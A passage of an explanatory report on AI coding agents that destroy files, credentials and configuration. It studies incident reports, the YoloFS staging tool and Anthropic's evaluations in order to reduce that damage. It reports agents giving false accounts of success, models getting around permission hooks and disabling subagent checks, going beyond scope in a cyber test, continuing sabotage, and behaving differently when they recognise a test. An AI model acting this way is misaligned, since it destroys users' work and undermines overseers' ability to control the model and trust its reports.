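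The Cline case is the closest to infrastructure configuration. It involved a `.env` file, which holds settings such as passwords and database addresses, one per line. After the rewrite, the file contained one variable and none of the existing credentials, much as a Namecheap domain is left with one record after a call that sends only one. Git often can't restore such a file, because teams usually keep secrets out of their repositories.

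Cline also destroyed one of its own settings files. While installing an MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools, it corrupted and then deleted the file that lists these servers. The user lost the configuration of every server, along with the access tokens. It is unclear how the file became corrupted or why Cline then deleted it. Deleting a broken file and starting again is a normal repair when the contents exist elsewhere. Here, the user could perhaps have rebuilt the list of servers from memory, but would have needed new tokens from each service.

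Some of this damage comes from ordinary code rather than a model's decisions. In another report, Gemini CLI loaded its settings at start-up, the user edited the settings file, and the program later saved its old copy over the user's version. A better model wouldn't have prevented this lost update.

Few of the reports mention infrastructure. In one that does, Claude Code ran a Git command that destroyed two days of uncommitted work on files for Pulumi, a tool similar to Terraform.

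### What agents report about their own damage

In 79% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent either gave the user no warning or gave a false account. One agent erased a file and then wrote "No problems occurred". Another deleted uncommitted files and claimed to have restored them from Git, which had never contained them.

The researchers call the false accounts lies, but a bug report can rarely show that the model had the right information and withheld it. In many cases, a simpler explanation is that nothing in the context window revealed the damage. The harness gives the model whatever a command prints, and a command that empties a file usually prints nothing. The model then continues from a conversation in which everything appears to have worked.

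This makes an agent's own summary a poor check on its work. Comparing the files with the last commit is more reliable and takes a few seconds.

### A command that empties files before reading them

Zhong and colleagues attribute 65% of the damage to shell commands that agents ran. A harness can inspect every call to its own editing tools, which lets it enforce a read-before-write rule, but a shell command starts another program that the harness doesn't control. In 77 of the 290 reports, restrictions on the built-in tools didn't cover the shell. Filters that block particular commands are unreliable because a different command can often have the same effect.

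Undo features have the same gap. Of the six harnesses the researchers examined, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could roll back only changes made with their built-in tools, and Codex had no rollback.

A post on Google's developer forum shows how much a short command can destroy. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes asking Antigravity to reorganise the code of some firmware, the software built into a device. The agent ran a Python command on each file that was equivalent to this:

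```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Python evaluates what comes before `.write` first, so the command doesn't read the file, transform the text and write the result back in that order, although it appears to.

1. `open(path, "w")` opens the file for writing, which empties it immediately.
2. `open(path, "r").read()` reads the file, which is now empty, and returns no text.
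3. `transform` makes its changes to no text.
4. `write` saves the result.

About 54 source files were affected, and many were left with only a single newline character, probably because `transform` adds one at the end. Git counted roughly 6,000 deleted lines, or about 110 per file. The agent had reported a successful build, but the build had run before the command, so it didn't test the damaged files. Antigravity's undo button did nothing and gave no error. _Z11 restored the files from Git and lost the uncommitted work.

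Google's staff couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the version and the logs, so the forum post is the only evidence that Antigravity wrote this command. Anyone can confirm how the command fails by running that line of Python on a scratch file.

As in the Cursor bug, the incomplete read happened inside the program that wrote the file, so how much the agent had read made no difference.

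### Writing to a temporary file

The smallest fix is to read the file on one line and open it for writing on a later one. This puts the steps in the right order, but the file is still briefly empty or half written. If the program crashes then, the old text is gone and the new text is incomplete.

The usual remedy is to write the new version to a temporary file and then rename it:

```
text = open(path).read()
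with open(path + ".tmp", "w") as f:
    f.write(transform(text))
os.replace(path + ".tmp", path)
```

The original stays intact until the last line. On Linux and macOS, the rename happens in a single step if both files are on the same filesystem, so another program that opens the file gets either the old version or the new one. The method would have made Antigravity's mistake harmless, because opening the temporary file first would have emptied only that file.

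It matters more for configuration than for source code, because some programs reload their configuration whenever the file changes. Such a program, reading the shop file just after it was emptied, would find a valid YAML file that declares no services.

Harnesses need the same protection for their own settings. galz10 (2026) proposed it for the file in which Gemini CLI records the folders a user trusts. The proposal also blocks changes to that file if the program failed to load it properly. This check addresses the problem of an incomplete view, which the rename doesn't, because a rename will install the new shop file even if it lacks `receipts`.

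### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the disk, so it covers changes made by a Python script as well as those made by an editing tool. Its three parts are staging, snapshots and permissions.

Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. When a command opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and records that the path leads to the copy. If the command empties the file on opening it, as Antigravity's did, YoloFS creates a new empty file in the store and leaves the original unchanged. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only records that the path leads to no file.

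Suppose the agent rewrites the shop file without `receipts` and deletes an old backup of it.

| Path | What the agent's commands find | What is on the real disk |
|---|---|---|
| `shop.yaml` | A staged copy with two services | The original with three services |
| `shop-old.yaml` | No file | The original |

At the end of the session, the user can review the differences and then commit them to the real disk, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes.

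Snapshots let the agent correct mistakes as it works. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and saves the state at that point. In the paper's example, an agent wants to delete the files produced by a build, whose names end in `.o`, but types `rm * .o` with a stray space, which deletes everything in the folder. YoloFS lists the source code file `main.c` among the deleted files, so the agent returns to the previous snapshot and runs the command without the space. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, in case the user wants to see them or the agent finds that going back was a mistake.

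YoloFS uses permissions to control actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a password. The user sets rules for files and folders, and a folder's rule applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it. A rule can allow access, deny it, permit only reading, or make YoloFS prompt the user when a command tries to use the file. The user can apply the answer once or save it as a rule. For example, a team could let an agent work freely in most of a project but give it read-only access to the production settings.

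A permission prompt about a file is often clearer than one about a command. To replace one word in one file, Codex produced a multi-line script with its own error handling and offered to stop asking about any command starting with `sed -i`. Accepting would have let it edit any file in place with `sed`, whereas YoloFS would have prompted the user about the one file.

In the researchers' speed tests, YoloFS read and wrote a large file within 2% of the normal speed. In a longer test based on work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

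### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use the snapshots, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command does something destructive. For instance, a code formatter deletes the documentation, and a packaging script deletes the source code. The agent could find the problem in some projects by reading a short script, but in others the destructive code was hidden in a compiled program.

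Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. Copilot did the same, though it asked in a different task. Gemini caused damage in nine tasks and failed to run the command in two. Codex asked for permission every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. It didn't mention the harmful effects when it asked.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks without being told to look for it. After the formatter ran, Claude Code saw the deletions, went back to the previous snapshot, read the script and concluded that this was "not a legitimate formatter". This large improvement came from one extra piece of information after each command, which supports the idea that agents often carry on after causing damage because nothing shows them that it happened.

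YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* states that this set-up caught the damage in all 11 tasks. In three of them, the agent accepted the harmful changes, and only a careful user could have caught them before committing. No users reviewed changes in the experiment, so eight is the better figure.

In one of the three failures, a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original folder. In the other two, a command overwrote configuration files. In one of these, Claude Code saw that `config.json` and `.env` had been reset to production defaults and judged this "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the other, it read the changed files and mistook the changes for fixes. The agent reversed the damage in eight of the nine tasks that harmed other kinds of files, but in neither of the two that targeted configuration.

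Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible. A formatter shouldn't delete a README, so the deletion stands out. An installer often does change settings, and a wrong value looks much like a right one. A faulty rewrite of the shop file would be similarly hard to spot. The agent expects to see `shop.yaml` in the list of changed files, so that entry alone wouldn't alert it to the missing service. Even in the Antigravity case, a list of 54 modified files would have matched the task. The agent or the user would have had to look at the contents, or at least the file sizes, to notice the damage.

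The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. A deleted file is much easier to spot in a folder of five files than among the hundreds that a real build changes. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Fewer prompts on routine work

A second experiment used 112 simple tasks, such as copying, deleting or searching files, to test whether YoloFS interferes with an agent's work. Some of the tasks involved files outside the project folder.

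| Set-up | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Over 112 tasks, Claude Code needed about 45 prompts with YoloFS and 100 without it. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS did not prompt the user because it could still undo the changes. Outside the folder, prompts fell only slightly. Codex needed as few prompts as Claude Code with YoloFS, so any advantage over Codex would have to be in safety.

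The count leaves out the review at the end of the session because a prompt counted only if the agent couldn't continue without an answer. YoloFS moves part of the user's work to that review, and looking at all the changes once may well be more useful than being interrupted dozens of times. But if the user commits without reading, staging only delays the damage. A tired reviewer might accept a change like the 62-file commit that hid the loss of the Makefile's targets.

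These tasks also can't measure how often an agent would reverse a surprising but correct change, because each one required a single operation and no other changes. In real projects, a build may legitimately delete old files, and an agent that restored them would waste time or break the project.

### Changes that leave the computer

YoloFS can hold back only changes to local files. A request to a cloud provider takes effect immediately, and discarding the session afterwards doesn't reverse it. YoloFS therefore wouldn't have stopped the deletion of PocketOS's storage volume, or held back the Blended Labs commit once the agent had pushed it. The researchers treat protection for databases and cloud services as a separate problem, but say similar ideas may apply.

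Terraform could be particularly risky in this arrangement. The agent's commands use the staged files, so if an agent removes the database from the configuration and then runs `terraform apply`, Terraform will read the staged version and delete the real database, even though the original configuration file on disk is unchanged.

Discarding a session could even erase Terraform's record of servers that are still running. If Terraform keeps its state on the same computer, a run that creates servers will record them in a staged copy of the state file. That record is lost if the user rejects the session or the agent returns to an earlier snapshot. The next plan would then propose creating the servers again, which is roughly how the trouble at DataTalks.Club began. The paper doesn't test this case, but it follows from how the two programs work.

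A safer arrangement is to let the agent edit the files and produce a plan inside YoloFS, then apply the plan outside it once someone has reviewed and committed the changes. The permission rules can help enforce this by denying the agent access to any file that holds credentials for changing production. The agent would then need separate, read-only credentials to produce a plan.

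## Anthropic's tests of destructive actions by its models

Staging and permissions limit how much damage an agent can do, and developers also try to train models to cause less damage. Anthropic has tested its models for destructive actions in two ways and published the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. One test puts the model in a simulated production system, and the other resumes real Claude Code sessions from just before something went wrong. The results had improved sharply by April 2026, but Anthropic reported a regression in June.

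### A simulated production system

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its main new concern about the model is recklessness, meaning actions that serve the user's goal but lead to results the user wouldn't endorse. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives an example from an early version of the model. When asked to end one evaluation, the model took down all evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

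The simulated test starts with a task that is already half finished. The task is clear but hard to complete without side effects, time is short and no human is available to ask. Suppose an agent has to finish deploying the shop's `payments` service and finds that the disk is full (this scenario is invented). It could fail in two ways:

- Deleting a large folder that belongs to another team would count as destructive.
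- Giving up at the first error, without looking for a safe way to free some space, would count as ineffective.

To pass, the agent has to investigate and then do something prudent, such as removing its own old build files. Ineffective runs count as failures, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. Another model makes up the output of each tool call, so no real system is at risk.

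Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%. The summary gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic states the last figure in its text and describes a significant improvement over all previous models, but the other two figures appear only in a chart. These rates include ineffective runs as well as destructive ones, so the 25.0% figure does not mean that Opus 4.5 damaged something in a quarter of its runs.

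Anthropic's description doesn't give the number of runs, which matters for a rate as low as 0.3%. In 1,000 runs, that would be three destructive runs, and a repeat of the test could easily produce one or five.

### Resuming a session before the damage

The other test uses sessions in which Claude models really did something destructive while working inside Anthropic.

1. Anthropic finds a session in which a model acted destructively without permission, for example by deleting files or killing jobs.
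2. It cuts the transcript off just before that action.
3. A model continues from there, as if the earlier part of the session were its own work.
4. Another model judges whether the continuation is destructive.

In April, each model took only one further action. The summary reports destructive rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic confirms that Mythos Preview did better but warns that the size of the gap depends heavily on which sessions the test uses, partly because a model is more likely to repeat a destructive action when it continues one of its own sessions.

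Allowing only one action may also have made the models look safer than they are. An agent that would list the files in a folder and then delete them would pass, because the test ends after the listing.

Anthropic fixed this in the tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Models could now take up to eight actions. Reading a file from the original session returned its real contents, and Opus 4.7 simulated the results of other tool calls. Opus 4.7 also scored the models' behaviour from 0 to 10 on several dimensions, such as destructiveness and scope of impact.

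Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to take destructive actions, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to have a larger impact, for instance by changing a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic calls this "an apparent regression".

| Model | Failures in the simulated system | Resumed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | No figure |
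| Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 40–48% destructive |
| Mythos Preview | 0.8% | 18–25% destructive |
| Opus 4.8 | No figure | Less destructive than Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 | No figure | Similar to Mythos Preview, with larger impact |

### Why the rates are so far apart

For Mythos Preview, one test gives a destructive rate of 0.3% and the other about 20%. The main reason is selection. Every resumed session has already reached a point where a model did something destructive, and most sessions never get there. If an agent reached such a point in one session out of 100 and acted destructively 20% of the time, the overall rate would be

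0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2% of sessions.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the two results don't have to conflict. The 20% describes how a model behaves at a point known to be dangerous, so it can't be used to estimate how a model behaves in everyday work.

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, total failures in the simulated system fell by a factor of ten, while the destructive rate in resumed sessions roughly halved. The resumed sessions are probably the better guide to how the models behave once a session has gone wrong, since they come from real work. Even Opus 4.6 chose a non-destructive action more than half the time when it resumed at the same point, so whether a model does damage is partly chance.

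Anthropic adds that destructive behaviour is rare in absolute terms and that it flags only 1–2% of sessions, presumably ordinary internal ones. If so, flagged sessions are not very rare for a company that runs thousands of them, although a flagged action can be as minor as skipping an automatic check before a Git commit.

### The 5.1 and 5.2 models

The trend is hard to follow after June because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section on destructive actions. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. In a broad automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5.

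While monitoring its own staff's sessions, Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission hooks and occasionally starting subagents with permission checks disabled. This matters to teams that rely on a hook to block whole-file writes. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of completions, but a completion is a single model response. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, a session with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one such case.

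*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the November models section by section. It covers sandbox escapes and the publication of harmful software packages, but has no section on destructive actions in production. The review concentrates on what is new, so it may have left out older tests that Anthropic still runs. The last figure in the fall from 25.0% to 0.8% is for Mythos Preview, and there is no good basis for extending the trend to the 5.2 models.

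### What the tests don't measure

Neither test measures whether a model overwrites a file it has read only partly or not at all, and none of Anthropic's published examples shows this. In the closest example, from a list of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers, the model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. The broad audit also scores models on whether they misrepresent the contents of files, but a model can describe the first 2,083 lines of a file accurately and still delete the rest.

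The resumed-session test would probably miss most omissions. Anthropic picks sessions in which a model acted without adequate authorisation or broke an explicit constraint, but an agent that rewrites `shop.yaml` usually has permission to edit it. The judge sees the model's tool calls but not its reasoning. A write that drops `receipts` looks like any other write unless the judge compares it with the old file. Davineni's experiment made this comparison field by field.

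The two kinds of failure may also have different causes. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model recognises reckless actions as transgressive while it takes them, and training can target that recognition. An agent that drops 917 lines it never saw doesn't know it is deleting them, so there is no such recognition to target.

More careful models might still make fewer omissions. According to the summary, Mythos Preview was less destructive when researchers strengthened internal features linked to caution and rigour, because it deliberated more before acting. A model that deliberates more may also be more likely to check whether it has the whole file. This is plausible but untested, so the trend is evidence of greater care in general, not of fewer omissions. It can't show that newer models can safely overwrite a file without reading it first.

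### A developer that tests its own models

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It designs and runs the tests, uses its own models as judges, and decides which results to publish. The simulated production test produced the most impressive figures in April but doesn't appear among the June results on destructive actions.

Anthropic published a regression in its most capable model at the time, which counts in its favour because a company that only wanted good publicity would have left that out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a similar result when it gave models transcripts in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. The harm is different from the one in Anthropic's test, but the design is similar, and Mythos 5 was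 again worse than Opus 4.8 at stopping something that had already begun.

The nonprofit Meridian Labs and AISI ran a public set of 173 test scenarios to compare models from several companies, using judges from three of those companies. Mythos 5 roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best overall score on misaligned behaviour, though the testers noted that it took the initiative somewhat more readily. None of the six published scores measures destructive actions separately.

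The most worrying outside result comes from a cybersecurity test by the UK AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The 21% rate doesn't carry over to agents editing configuration, which work under very different conditions. But the result shows that a model with low rates in its developer's tests can behave much worse in a setting those tests don't cover.

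### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. When AISI asked Mythos 5 to tell real sessions from synthetic copies, it was right 84% of the time, where guessing would presumably give 50%. This matters particularly for the resumed-session test, which continues real sessions with simulated tool results. However, recognising a copy when asked doesn't show that the model behaves differently because of it, and in AISI's main sabotage evaluation Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test.

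Newer models appear to act more often on their awareness of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

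One small experiment gives a rough idea of how much recognising a test might change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and cheating isn't the same as deleting a database. But if destructive actions responded as strongly as Fable 5.2's cheating did, a test that the model recognised would understate its rate of destructive actions by a factor of about five.

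A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation. In a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This is harmless when the model is right about the simulation. But when Anthropic reviewed several real incidents during cybersecurity tests, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. An agent that mistakes production for a test environment could do similar harm to a company's database.

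Test awareness makes the published rates less certain, and they could be too low or too high. The rates for the 5.2 models seem more likely to be too low, given peralice's result.

### A thousand risky sessions

Even an accurate low rate leads to incidents if a team runs enough sessions. Suppose that an agent does something destructive in 0.1% of risky sessions, meaning those in which it has access to production and runs into an obstacle. The chance that it gets through 1,000 such sessions without a failure is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance of at least one failure is

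1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

| Failure rate per risky session | 100 sessions | 1,000 sessions | 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row uses Mythos Preview's destructive rate in the simulated system. Anthropic designed those scenarios to elicit destructive actions, so a team might need many thousands of ordinary sessions to encounter 1,000 equally risky ones. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in a few kinds of task, a team may have no accidents or the same one repeatedly, depending on which tasks it does.

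A team can't easily check such a rate for itself, because it would need about 3,000 risky sessions in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Limiting what a single failure can destroy is more practical. With deletion protection on and a tested backup that the agent can't reach, the one failure expected in 1,000 sessions might take an afternoon to repair instead of destroying the company's data.
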